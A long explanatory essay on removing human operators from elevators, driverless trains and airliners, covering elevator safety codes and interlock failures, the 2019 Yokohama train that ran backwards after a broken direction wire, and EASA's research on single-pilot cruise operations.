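The sample was small, and nearly all of it came from class B buildings with cheap equipment, so the national rate of misuse may have been lower. The survey also did not record who had left the switches on. But the switch was in the car, within the operator's reach, and a stalled car inconvenienced the operator most. An operator could therefore make an elevator less safe as well as safer. Passengers in a push-button car without an emergency switch cannot make it less safe in this way.

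Modern rules apply the same principle to mechanics. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Devices and Control Equipment* prohibits any permanent device that disables a required electrical protection, except those the regulations allow. A mechanic on the roof of a car can move it only while holding down a control, at no more than 150 feet per minute and with every door closed.

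### Rules for each part

ASME published the national code in 1921. According to Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 1*, the committee in charge had no members from the elevator industry, although 24 of the 55 outside contributors worked in it. The code has been called A17 since its second edition in 1925.

The first edition contained 99 rules, most of them about a particular component or hazard. Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3* quotes several. A passenger car had to have enclosed sides and a top, an emergency exit at least 16 inches wide, and an electric contact on every door or gate. The bolts holding a counterweight together had to have lock nuts with cotter pins.

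In 1921, the code already adjusted its rules for elevators without operators. The rule on gate contacts had an exception for "button-control" elevators, which could run with the car gate open if nobody was inside. The article does not explain why, but one likely purpose was to let an empty car answer a call after the last rider left the gate open.

Oakes and Dickinson also drafted requirements for parts to fail safely. A worn-out or broken door contact should prevent the elevator from starting. An interlock should not depend on a stretched spring or a single electrical circuit to keep the car still. California's present rules are stricter. The car must not be able to run with a door unlocked, even if any one relay sticks or a wire accidentally touches ground.

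Accident data sometimes contradicted rules that seemed sensible. To keep people from tripping, many mechanical interlocks kept a door locked unless the car was within three or four inches of the landing. Oakes and Dickinson obtained a list of tripping accidents in 1919 from a large insurer and found that more had happened with the car within three inches of the landing than with it further away. They compared this to a pavement, where people trip over a slight bump but almost never over a kerb. They advised better lighting at the threshold and did not insist on the three-inch limit.

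### Tests, inspections and old machines

A rule about a component is useful only if someone checks that the component meets it. Gray's *The First Elevator Inspectors' Manual* describes how the code's writers expected inspectors to check elevators in 1937. Two inspectors carried out the acceptance test on a new elevator. They loaded the car to its full rated weight and timed it between floors, then tested the safety brake, the speed at which the governor tripped, the interlocks and the emergency release, among other things.

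Routine inspections of elevators already in use needed only simple tools. The inspector tapped the overhead wheels with a hammer and listened for the dull sound of a crack. To find cracks too fine to see, the inspector wiped oil over the metal and coated it with chalk, and oil seeping from a crack showed through. On automatic elevators, the inspector checked whether the floor buttons stuck and whether the stop and alarm buttons worked. The manual also warned about building staff who kept an elevator running by replacing its fuses with nails or heavy wire. As with the emergency switch, people disabled a protection because it kept stopping the machine.

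The code also had to address thousands of older elevators. From 1925, it gave rules a "key number" that indicated how soon an existing elevator should comply. A 0 meant immediately, and a 6, 12 or 24 meant within that many months. A 3 meant when the owner next replaced the part, a 2 left the decision to the local authority, and a 1 exempted existing elevators. The code expected older cities to apply few of the rules to existing elevators, because so many would have failed.

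The 1937 manual states that the code and the manual "have no legal force" until a state or city adopts them. Enforcement also varied. In one state that Oakes and Dickinson surveyed, people in many places did not seem to know that the law required interlocks, and owners often installed them only because an insurance inspector had told them to.

### The law on operators

Local laws determined which elevators needed an operator. Two nearly identical ordinances from the New York area, published in the online law library eCode360, required every passenger elevator except "full automatic push-button elevators" to be "in charge of a competent operator of reliable and industrious habits". The operator had to be at least 18 and have run an elevator under instruction. One of the ordinances treats elevators from before 26 August 1918 as existing installations, which suggests that the exemption dates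 from about then.

The exemption depended on the type of machine, so an owner did not have to show that a particular elevator had run safely with an operator before running it without one. The other conditions were the same for both kinds of elevator. The superintendent of buildings had to inspect a new elevator and issue a certificate before anyone used it, then inspect it again every three months. The second ordinance on eCode360 added a test of the safety devices at least once a year. After an accident, the owner had to notify the superintendent immediately. If part of the machinery had failed, nobody could remove it from the building without permission, and the public could read the investigator's report.

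Such an exemption works only if the law defines what counts as automatic. *Article 14. Elevators*, from New York City's 1938 code, defined automatic operation as a system in which briefly pressing a button makes the car start and then stop by itself at the corresponding floor. A car that moved only while someone held the button did not qualify, and neither did one that stopped by itself but needed an operator to start it.

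### The 700-foot speed limit

Some rules assumed that a person was operating the elevator. New York's building code of 1911 limited elevators to 700 feet per minute, about 8 miles per hour, because of what human operators could manage, according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021). In the late 1920s, the architects of the Empire State Building asked for elevators that ran at up to 1,200 feet per minute, because the top floors would have been almost useless without them.

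The ASME code committee and city officials campaigned for a higher limit. They argued that the new elevators stopped automatically at each floor, so human reflexes were no longer the constraint. The campaign succeeded, but the city could not change its code before late 1931, and the building was due to open on 1 May.

Otis therefore installed elevators that could run at the higher speed but limited them to 700 feet per minute. Once the code changed, Otis could adjust the controls of 54 elevators, and the city would inspect them at their new speeds. The ASME article, by two long-serving members of ASME's elevator committees, gives the committee much of the credit.

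The operators stayed in these cars. The city had accepted that a machine could take over one of their tasks, stopping the car accurately, and it removed only the restriction tied to that task. Even after the faster machine was built, it could run at full speed only after an inspection under the new conditions.

### Rules for passengers on their own

Without an operator to turn extra passengers away, people crowded into automatic cars, so the 1955 edition of the code required passenger elevators to be able to handle 25 percent more than their rated load. A related rule in California still allows a weighing device to keep an elevator from running only if the load is more than 125 percent of the minimum rated load.

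California's rules for automatic elevators also cover some small decisions that an operator would have made. Once a passenger has pressed a floor button and the car has started, nobody on a landing can send it the other way. After it stops at the passenger's floor, a call from another landing cannot move it for at least five seconds, unless the car door contact or emergency stop switch has operated first. This gives the passenger time to get out.

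Later changes dealt with rarer events. A timeline from the manufacturers' association, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Why you don't have to think twice about boarding an elevator*, lists several of these changes. From 1980, restrictors kept the doors locked if the car was more than 18 inches from a floor, which makes it harder for trapped passengers to climb out over an open shaft. In 2000, the American and Canadian codes called for a way to detect a car moving when it shouldn't with its doors open, and for a brake to stop it immediately. In 2007, an emergency phone replaced the alarm button, so that trapped passengers, who no longer had an operator in the car, could talk to someone trained to respond.

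Detailed rules for each part make it hard to introduce a new kind of part. In the early 2000s, manufacturers that wanted to hang cars from coated steel belts or synthetic ropes had to ask local authorities for exemptions. ASME and its Canadian counterpart responded in 2007 with a separate code, A17.7, which lets a manufacturer use a new design if it is as safe as one that follows the ordinary rules. An accredited outside organisation must check the manufacturer's analysis. This option depends on the older code, because it is hard to judge whether a new design is as safe without a well-understood one to compare it with.

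### When a mechanic bypasses the interlock

On 14 December 2011, a 41-year-old woman stepped into an elevator in the lobby of 285 Madison Avenue in New York. Two people already inside had pressed buttons for higher floors. The car shot upward with its doors open and killed her. ABC7 New York reported that the car had passed an inspection in June 2011, which found no safety concerns.

City investigators concluded in *DOI and DOB Issue Findings in Investigation of Fatal Elevator Incident* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2012) that a mechanic had bypassed the door safety circuit with a jumper wire, a wire that makes the controller behave as if the doors were closed. Mechanics commonly use jumper wires during repairs, which the rules allow if they remove the wires before the elevator returns to service. The mechanic insisted that he had restored the circuit, according to Salon (2012),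 but the forensic evidence indicated that he had not.

The maintenance company had also failed to ask the city to inspect the elevator before passengers used it again. The city suspended the licence of the company's owner and issued the company 23 violations, with a minimum penalty of $117,000. The building's owner received 11 violations. Inspectors then checked 658 elevators across the city and found no others in the same condition.

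An earlier death at a hospital in Houston shows why this kind of fault is hard to notice. Mechanics installed a new generator for an elevator, repaired a short circuit, tested the elevator and returned it to service. At some point someone had reconnected a wire to the terminal next to the correct one, which bypassed the door interlocks. According to *Hazards of Improper Elevator Controller Wiring* (2004), a bulletin from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, the elevator then ran for about 25 hours with no reported malfunction. A man tried to hold the closing doors and climb in, and the car moved and killed him.

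On a normal trip the doors close before the car leaves, so an elevator with a failed interlock can look the same as one with a working interlock. The difference appears only when someone is in the doorway at the wrong moment, so a day of trouble-free trips is no evidence that the interlock works. An inspection cannot catch a fault that arises afterwards, as the one at Madison Avenue did.

A better remedy is to have the controller test the door circuit continually. While the doors are open, the circuit should be broken. If it appears complete, something has bypassed a contact and the car should stay where it is. By 1 January 2020, all automatic elevators in New York City had to have a system that detects faulty door contacts, according to the Department of Buildings' *Changes to Elevator Door Monitoring System* (2016). Elevators with manually operated doors and gates are exempt, *Elevator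 World* notes.

Such upgrades take a long time to reach old elevators. According to Habitat (2019), New York's co-op and condominium boards have until 1 January 2027 to add an emergency brake. That deadline comes more than 25 years after the model codes called for a brake against unintended movement.

### What the modern figures show

Elevators in the United States killed about 26 people a year from 1992 to 2003, according to *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators* (McCann and Zaleski, 2006). About 14 of the 26 were working on or near the elevator, many of them in construction or repair. The other 12 were passengers, half of them at work. Doors still sometimes opened when the car was not there, and falls through them killed 18 of the 68 people who died as passengers at work over the 12 years.

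Injuries are much more common. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated from a survey of 90 hospitals that 9,800 elevator injuries in 1994 required hospitalisation. It put the accident rate at 0.015 per elevator per year, or one accident a year for every 67 elevators.

Figures for elevator use are rougher. The Los Angeles Times' *Elevator accident kills woman in Manhattan; such events are rare* (2011) repeats second-hand figures of 27 deaths and 18 billion passenger trips a year. The trip figure is an estimate, 900,000 elevators multiplied by an average of 20,000 riders each. Dividing it by the 12 passenger deaths a year from McCann and Zaleski gives about one death per 1.5 billion trips. The death and trip figures come from different years, and the trip figure is little more than a guess, so the true rate could easily be double or half that.

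Nobody could have demonstrated a rate that low before letting passengers ride alone. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, doing so would have taken 4.5 billion trips without a death, or 225 years for a trial of 1,000 elevators each making 20,000 trips a year. The case for unattended elevators had to rest mainly on the design of their parts and on inspection. The operating record could show that the doors were the main danger and that interlocks often failed, but it could not establish that the finished elevator was safe.

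Elevators are much safer than they were in the 1910s. Newspaper clippings from 1913 to 1918 recorded 978 deaths, about 175 a year, and must have missed some. Coroners counted 60 a year in Manhattan alone. But interlocks, enclosed shafts, codes and inspections spread during the same decades that operators were disappearing. The fall in deaths therefore shows that an elevator can be very safe without an operator, but not whether an operator would make it safer still.

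No study seems to have compared attended and unattended elevators directly. In 2019, Elevator World still described the accident record from 1920 to 1970, the period that matters most, as a subject for future research. Lerch claimed that automatic elevators were safer but gave no figures. A fair comparison would need accident and trip counts for both kinds of elevator, in similar buildings with the same doors and interlocks. It would also have to include accidents to operators, who were at risk on every trip. The dual-control elevators of the 1920s came close to allowing such a comparison, but their operators worked only at rush hour, so it would have had to adjust for crowding.

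## The driverless train that ran backwards in Yokohama in 2019

A driverless train runs in surroundings much like an elevator shaft. In Japan, such trains run mainly on lines built for them from the start, often on elevated tracks that people cannot easily enter, according to the Japan Deep Learning Association's *Report on the Session #7* (2021), which records talks by transport ministry officials. Platform gates stay shut until a train has stopped beside them, as an elevator's landing doors do. Automatic train protection applies the brakes if the train exceeds the speed limit for its stretch of track. A train's safe state is to be stopped, so a dangerous fault should make it brake.

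The railway industry grades automation by what onboard staff still do. The association's report lists these grades, including a grade 2.5 that is not in the international standard.

| Grade | Who is on board | What that person does | Where Japan used it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Drives by looking at the track ahead | Trams |
| 1 | Driver, sometimes a conductor | Drives the train | Ordinary lines with level crossings |
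| 2 | Driver | Starts the train, works the doors, stops it in an emergency, leads evacuations | Some subways |
| 2.5 | Attendant in the front cab | Stops the train in an emergency, leads evacuations | Nowhere |
| 3 | Attendant | Leads evacuations | Some monorails |
| 4 | Nobody | Nothing | Some purpose-built lines |

At grade 2, automation handles most routine control. At grade 2.5, a person still watches from the front cab and can stop the train. At grade 3, nobody has to sit in the front cab, and at grade 4 there is also nobody to lead passengers out.

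### The accident

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama is 10.8 kilometres long, and its small trains run on rubber tyres along a concrete track. The company that runs it removed the drivers in stages. Drivers operated the trains by hand when the line opened in 1989. From 1992 the trains ran automatically with crew on board, and from 1994 they ran without crew. In 2011 the company began to replace the original trains, the 1000 series, with a new design, the 2000 series.

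On the evening of 1 June 2019, a 2000 series train with 25 passengers was waiting at Shin-Sugita, a terminus where the track ends at a buffer. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) reconstructs its departure from the recorders:

- **20:14:40.** The ground equipment orders the train to set its direction to outbound, away from the buffer.
- **20:14:41.** The train reports that its direction is outbound.
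- **20:14:55.** The ground equipment orders it to depart.
- **20:14:57.** The train starts to move towards the buffer.
- **20:15:05.** It hits the buffer at 25 km/h, after 24.5 metres.

Engineers had designed the buffer for trains travelling at up to 10 km/h with their brakes on. The crash injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously, which in Japanese accident statistics means they needed more than 30 days of medical treatment. The emergency brake came on only after the impact, which had probably triggered it by jolting a door open.

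### One broken wire

Two wires carried the direction signal to the train's motor controllers. A voltage on the F wire meant outbound, and a voltage on the R wire meant inbound, towards Shin-Sugita. If neither wire was live, the controllers kept the last direction in memory.

In the first car, the F wire was part of a bundle that had rested on the sharp edge of a steel rail, probably since the car was built. Vibration gradually wore through the wire's 0.4-millimetre insulation. About an hour before the accident, the wire touched the steel, short-circuited and burned through. The train kept running normally until it next had to change from inbound to outbound.

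| Departure | Direction ordered | F wire | R wire | Direction of the motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15 from Shin-Sugita | Outbound | Breaks on the way | Dead | Outbound, from memory after the break |
| 19:43 from Kanazawa-Hakkei | Inbound | Dead | Live | Inbound |
| 20:15 from Shin-Sugita | Outbound | Dead | Dead | Inbound, from memory |

Cutting the power when the wire short-circuited might have prevented the accident, but the circuit breaker did not trip. It was rated at 15 amperes because it also supplied the motor controllers, and in a re-enactment the short circuit lasted only 0.27 seconds, too briefly to trip it. The board concluded that a separate 5-ampere breaker for the direction wires would probably have tripped and stopped the train.

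### What the confirmation confirmed

The design of the 2000 series trains was not fail-safe, because a break in the direction circuit left the previous direction command in force. In a fail-safe design, such as an elevator's door circuit, a break stops the car.

The ground equipment checked the train's direction before sending it off, but relied on the wrong wire. The train's report that it was set to outbound came from a wire that selected which end's driving desk was in use, and that wire was intact and correctly set. The report therefore showed that the train had received the order, but not that the order had reached the motors.

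The designers had planned to take the report from the F and R wires. But a train that overshot its stopping place had to back up a little to line up with the platform gates. During this manoeuvre the F and R wires switched over while the train's assigned direction stayed the same, so the ground equipment would have registered a mismatch. To avoid these false errors, a design meeting moved the report to the desk wire, which the 1000 series had also used. This removed a protection along with the nuisance, as happened with the elevators' emergency switch.

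Two other protections could have stopped the train. One was meant to detect backward movement by comparing the rotation of the wheels with the live direction wire. Because both wires were dead, it had nothing to compare the rotation with and did not act.

The other was a short protected section at the end of the track, where a train moving too fast triggers an emergency stop. The train picked up the signal for this section through an antenna in its leading car. Because the train was officially outbound, the active antenna was in the car furthest from the buffer, where the signal still allowed 40 km/h. According to the board's measurements, the antenna would have entered the protected section 86 millimetres after the other end of the train hit the buffer.

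All three checks relied on the assumption that the train would move in its assigned direction, so one broken wire made them all fail. They gave much less protection than three independent checks would have.

### The missing function

Three dispatchers were on duty in the control room, one for power and other facilities and two for all the trains and stations. None of them noticed the train reversing until the emergency stop, according to SoraNews24 (2019). The two watching the trains told investigators there had been no alarm before departure. They learned what had happened from a passenger on the train's intercom and from station staff.

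The train reached 25 km/h in 24.5 metres, so it accelerated at about 1 metre per second squared. If the emergency brake slowed it at the same rate, someone would have had to apply the brake within about five seconds of the start to stop the train before the buffer. A dispatcher could have done this only by looking at the right screen at the right moment and reacting at once. A driver in the cab would have felt the train move the wrong way and had a brake within reach.

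The company had removed the operator without providing another way to notice faults, specifically that the train was going the wrong way. Recovery was still possible because the emergency brake worked and the dispatchers could stop any train remotely. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, people are expected to detect backward running and make an emergency stop on a train with a crew, but the equipment has to do this on an unattended train.

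*Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) traces the fault to a motor control system that followed the design of earlier trains with drivers. But ordinary Japanese trains generally also have a circuit that blocks the order to accelerate unless a direction wire is live. The 1000 series lacked that circuit, but its motor controllers had no memory and, the board presumes, would not have moved the train after a break in the wire. The 2000 series used the memory from ordinary trains with the circuit design of the 1000 series, which had no such block. Both had worked well before, and the hazard came from combining them.

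### How the design got through

The company and the vehicle manufacturer held 32 design review meetings, and 31 more that included the makers of individual devices. They considered what would happen if some of the control wires broke, but didn't consider a break in the direction wires.

Part of the problem was that each company thought another was responsible for the whole system. The railway company had never replaced its trains before and believed the vehicle manufacturer was responsible for the entire design. The manufacturer had never designed this type of train and believed the device makers were responsible for the safety of their own devices. The maker of the motor controllers assumed other equipment would check the direction before signaling the motors to run. The manufacturer also relied on the backward-movement detector as a backup, but the detector's maker regarded it as a secondary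 function, meant for trains that roll back slowly on a hill.

Inspections did not find the fault either. Staff had looked over the train two days before the accident, and the monthly inspection on 21 May had recorded its wiring as good. The damaged part of the wire was hidden in a bundle behind other equipment, and the board thought periodic inspections could hardly have predicted the break. The factory had a better chance to find the fault but did not inspect the finished wiring in that spot.

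The train had covered about 522,000 kilometres, equal to about 48,000 one-way trips along the line, but its response to a break in the F wire had never been tested. After the accident, investigators cut the wire on another 2000 series train, and it also set off in the wrong direction.

### Drivers return for three months

Trains started running again three days after the accident, with drivers. According to Japan Today, the company ran about 60 percent of its usual service and made the trains accelerate more slowly when departing. The transport minister said that driverless service would resume only after the company had found the cause and taken steps to prevent another accident.

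The ministry (MLIT) also brought together the country's other operators of automatic trains. Some of them had posted staff on the platforms where trips began. A study group let them withdraw these observers on 14 June, after checks showed that their trains would not move if a direction wire broke. Dispatchers watched departures more closely until 19 July, when the group had also ruled out other causes of reversing. Its findings are in MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019). The 2000 series lacked a suitable safeguard, although all six of the other companies already had one. They compared several sources of information about direction, and their trains would not depart if any of these disagreed.

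The Yokohama company made four changes to the control system:

1. The report to the ground equipment now comes from the F and R wires, which form a loop through the whole train so that a break anywhere shows up. The train cannot depart if both wires are dead.
2. The motors run only if one of the two wires is live.
3. The emergency brake comes on if the train moves while both wires are dead.
4. Trains no longer back up automatically after overshooting a platform. Someone corrects the position by hand.

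The fourth change returned a small task to people, because automating it had made the direction circuit more complicated and less reliable. The company also protected the wiring on all its 2000 series trains and carried out a hazard analysis of the whole automatic system. The Railway Technical Research Institute evaluated the four changes and found them effective. Ministry staff attended night-time tests in August, and unattended service resumed on 31 August 2019, as the Japan Deep Learning Association reports.

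In 2021 the safety board recommended that designers of unattended trains agree at the start on who is responsible for the whole system, and then look systematically for hazards. One method works back from an accident to its possible causes, and another works forward from the failure of a part to its effects. Either could have revealed the broken-wire problem on paper, but only if the analysts knew about the memory in the motor controllers.

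### The record of driverless metros

The company said this was the first accident on the line since it opened. It had run trains without crews for 25 years, but the first 17 of those years came before the 2000 series, so its good record when it introduced the new trains was evidence about the safety of the earlier ones.

Driverless metros have spread widely since the first one opened in 1981. The international public transport association UITP counted 1,026 kilometres of fully automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, in its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). Five years later there were 2,279 kilometres in 60 cities, 11 percent of the world's metro length, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Riyadh has since opened a 176-kilometre driverless network, according to Gulf News' *List* (2025).

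These lines had 9 percent of the world's metro cars in 2023. If they also carried around a tenth of the 58 billion metro passengers that year, they provided nearly 6 billion trips. Serious accidents caused by the automation must be rare for so many cities to keep building such lines, but in 1993 an automated train in Osaka malfunctioned and injured more than 200 passengers. UITP counts lines, cars and passengers but not injuries, so its figures cannot show whether driverless metros are safer than metros with drivers.

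### Passengers with no crew

Stopping a train does not always end the danger to its passengers. On 7 October 2021, an earthquake shook Tokyo while an unattended train with 29 passengers was running on a viaduct of the Nippori-Toneri Liner. A dispatcher pressed the emergency stop for all trains. The unattended train's front wheels left the track, and eight people were injured.

According to Ishida and Ogawa's *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit* (2024), the earthquake sensors had cut the power automatically. About ten minutes later, the dispatcher, who did not know that the train had derailed, had the power restored to move the train to the next station and let the passengers out. Sparks flew from under the floor and smoke entered the cars. A passenger reported this on the emergency phone and said that someone was bleeding from the head.

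A crew member on board could have told the dispatcher about the derailment before anyone restored the power. The safety board recommended keeping the power off after a strong earthquake until staff have checked the trains and the track, and said cameras inside the cars were desirable. Communist members of Tokyo's assembly demanded staff on the trains and in the stations, which had none. They argued that the injured had not received proper first aid, according to Japan Press Weekly (2021), which supports the party. In Yokohama, the train crashed at one of the line's three staffed stations, and employees were on board helping passengers about three minutes later.

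## Why Europe's aviation regulator kept the second airline pilot

Unlike a driverless train, which can brake to a stop when something fails, an airliner has no safe state until it lands, and over an ocean the nearest runway may be hours away. The current proposal for airliners would remove only one of the two pilots, and at first only for part of the flight.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers approached EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, about two ways of relaxing this requirement. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would take off and land together, but one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), which might follow, one pilot would fly the whole way.

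Pilots already spend some time alone at the controls. Under current guidance, one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes during the cruise, then needs 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The new proposal would extend the time alone to as much as two and a half hours.

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage a long cruise, given some new systems, procedures and training. Some aircraft can already automatically steer away from a collision or descend after losing cabin pressure. In 2022 Airbus listed seven aims for an aircraft suited to eMCO, including managing a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break.

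The commercial aim is to need fewer pilots on long-haul flights. But Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and saw no sign of such a change.

### Equivalent safety, and who has to show it

EASA required the new arrangement to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. Because this standard is relative, nobody has to agree on an acceptable number of accidents. Manufacturers may compensate for the missing pilot with measures such as better automation or help from the ground.

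The manufacturers told Zon and Roelen that their aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support handovers, but did not explain how these would work. The researchers therefore could not estimate how effective the systems would be, and concluded that nobody could assume equivalent safety until clear solutions existed.

Regulators already allow some small jets, such as the HondaJet, to fly with one pilot if the autopilot works. They accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash, so this approval does not carry over to airliners.

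EASA commissioned the research from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in June 2025. The hazard assessment covered about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking. For each one, the researchers looked at what the second pilot does today and what could replace it.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure was one of the hardest cases. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the average time between visits is about two hours and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer. If the need became urgent, the only alert pilot would have to leave the controls to someone who had just woken up.

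### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen argued that an automatic monitor should perform at least as well. A colleague can pick up many signs, such as closing eyes, sweating or an illogical command, and can ask whether something is wrong. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation.

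Each substitute had a weakness. Eye trackers might not work reliably with sunglasses or in changing light, and pilots would probably reject sensors attached to their bodies. Software could look for strange commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for long stretches of a cruise. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

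Sudden medical incapacitation happens less than once per million flight hours, but pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours. The second figure is rough because the survey did not define "subtle" and the answers probably include tiredness. If it is close, drowsiness is a much more common danger than sudden incapacitation, and harder for a machine to detect.

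*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. In 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Another 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison is most relevant to SiPO, because eMCO would still have a second pilot who could be woken, provided a system detected the problem and the autopilot kept flying.

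### Two people checking each other

In a normal crew, one pilot flies and the other monitors the first pilot's settings and decisions. Pilots in the EASA study described an error that this can catch. A controller gives a new heading, and the pilot repeats it correctly but enters a different number. The controller hears the correct heading, so the error is likely to go unnoticed unless someone else checks the setting.

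A pilot flying alone must check their own work, and whatever caused a mistake may also cause them to miss it. The Yokohama train had a similar weakness, because its three protections all relied on the same assumption about direction. Two pilots aren't fully independent either, since they read the same instruments, but one can still question the other's misunderstanding.

Software could take over some of this checking, for example by blocking an irreversible action until it has confirmed that the action is correct. A decision such as where to land with a sick passenger is much harder to check automatically. The researchers found no technology or procedure that made up for the loss of cross-checking.

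### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports tests of nine two-pilot crews in an Airbus A350 full-flight simulator in Munich in September 2024. All 18 pilots were men, and almost all were current or former airline pilots. The researchers excluded pilots who worked for manufacturers. The pilot in command always rested while the other pilot flew alone.

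Each crew flew two scenarios:

- **A sick passenger.** Off Portugal, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger, who lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile Lisbon, the obvious place to land, closed because of strong winds. The lone pilot had to judge when to wake the captain.
- **A double hydraulic failure.** At the edge of the North Atlantic, one hydraulic system overheated, which required the pilot to call the captain back. As the captain sat down, a second system failed.

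In both scenarios, the captain was supposed to wait 15 minutes after the call before acting or joining in decisions, to allow for grogginess. The pilots then rated their mental workload from 0 to 10 and answered questions about their situational awareness (their grasp of what was happening), for a total score out of 70.

| Median self-rating | Sick passenger | Hydraulic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload of the pilot flying, before the captain resumed duty | 3.0 | 7.9 |
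| Mental workload of the pilot flying, afterwards | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Awareness of the pilot flying, before the captain resumed duty | 39.0 | 32.8 |
| Awareness of the returning captain, before resuming duty | 49.6 | 46.9 |

Most pilots handled the sick passenger comfortably on their own. In the hydraulic failure, two rated their workload at the maximum of 10 and two at zero. Several said the A350's automation made the failure manageable and it would have been much harder in an older Airbus. This supports the manufacturers' argument, at least for the newest aircraft and failures that the aircraft diagnoses itself.

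The awareness scores are harder to interpret. The captains, who had missed the start of the emergency, scored higher than the pilots who had been there throughout. They may have caught up quickly from the displays, as many of them said. But the score also rises when a situation feels less demanding, and the captains had less to do.

The video recordings showed errors that the ratings could not. One pilot set off for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and realized this only while explaining the situation to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and an alarm alerted him. In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose where to divert before the captain was back on duty, and in 4 of those the crew later changed the destination.

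Captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs. Several pilots called it artificial, and a captain who is legally responsible for the flight has good reason not to sit and watch. A safety case that relied on this rule would depend on behaviour that most of these captains did not show, even in a simulator.

Deciding when to wake the captain was also difficult. In the sick-passenger scenario, four pilots called the captain early, and five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Some said they would hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason. If airlines ever used the extra sleep to schedule longer flights, waking the captain could also make the crew run out of legal working hours before reaching the destination, a pressure the simulator could not reproduce.

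The experiment could reveal problems but not show whether eMCO was as safe as flying with a normal crew. No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots on duty from the start. Even if all nine crews had performed perfectly, the true failure rate in such emergencies could have been as high as 28 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Waking up to an engine fire

The resting captains in Munich spent their breaks in a briefing room or coffee bar, so they were not groggy when they returned. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) ran a smaller study with real sleep, described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*. They put five crews in an A320 simulator early in the morning and recorded the resting pilot's brain activity.

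For three crews, the captain had to wake the sleeping first officer after about an hour because an airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. For the other two crews, the fire started about 40 minutes after the planned end of the rest. The crews with a newly woken pilot completed the emergency steps about as quickly as the others. But one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to help, so his captain dealt with the fire alone.

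Five crews are too few to show that waking up is harmless, and earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The pilots left awake were also a concern, because four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo period and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Arriving at three in the morning probably contributed, but real long-haul flights also run overnight.

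### What "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" means

EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, but it did not call eMCO unsafe. Nobody had estimated how many more accidents, if any, eMCO would cause, and the studies were too small to produce an estimate. They therefore do not prove that solo cruising is dangerous.

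In certification, the proposer carries the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence is enough to keep the two-pilot rule. A manufacturer can return with new evidence, and it knows which gaps to fill. If the regulator had instead found that flying alone was dangerous in itself, a better monitor or checklist might not be enough to change the decision.

Zon and Roelen may have applied the test more strictly than its wording requires. EASA asked for equivalent safety overall, so an improvement in one area could make up for a loss in another. For example, a pilot who has slept for two hours might land the aircraft better. The researchers looked for equivalence in each situation and concluded that eMCO did not meet the test in some of them. Their study could not determine whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested, so an overall gain is possible but unproven.

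The agency described a future "Smart Cockpit" that would need to come first. It would reduce the pilot's workload, monitor the crew's performance, alertness and possible incapacitation, and protect against security threats. Airlines would start by using these technologies with two pilots on board, and the data from those flights would have to show a safety benefit. A second pilot is useful in such a trial because the airline can compare the monitor's warnings with what the second pilot noticed. But a good record with two pilots would not show how well one pilot would cope alone.

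Flying the whole way with one pilot would require more. During takeoff and landing, the aircraft would have to detect the pilot's incapacitation almost instantly and fly itself. An aircraft that could do this would leave the pilot mostly monitoring the automation, which Bainbridge argued people do badly. A pilot on the ground could help, but only over a secure and reliable data link, and having one for each flight would save no labour.

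### Unions, manufacturers and an American reversal

EASA consulted both manufacturers, including Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, and pilots' associations, according to Ferraiuolo (2025) in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*. The subject was so sensitive that the project avoided conferences and social media. EASA had already said in its January 2025 safety plan that cockpits would need to change first, according to Gilbert in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, so the June conclusion surprised few people.

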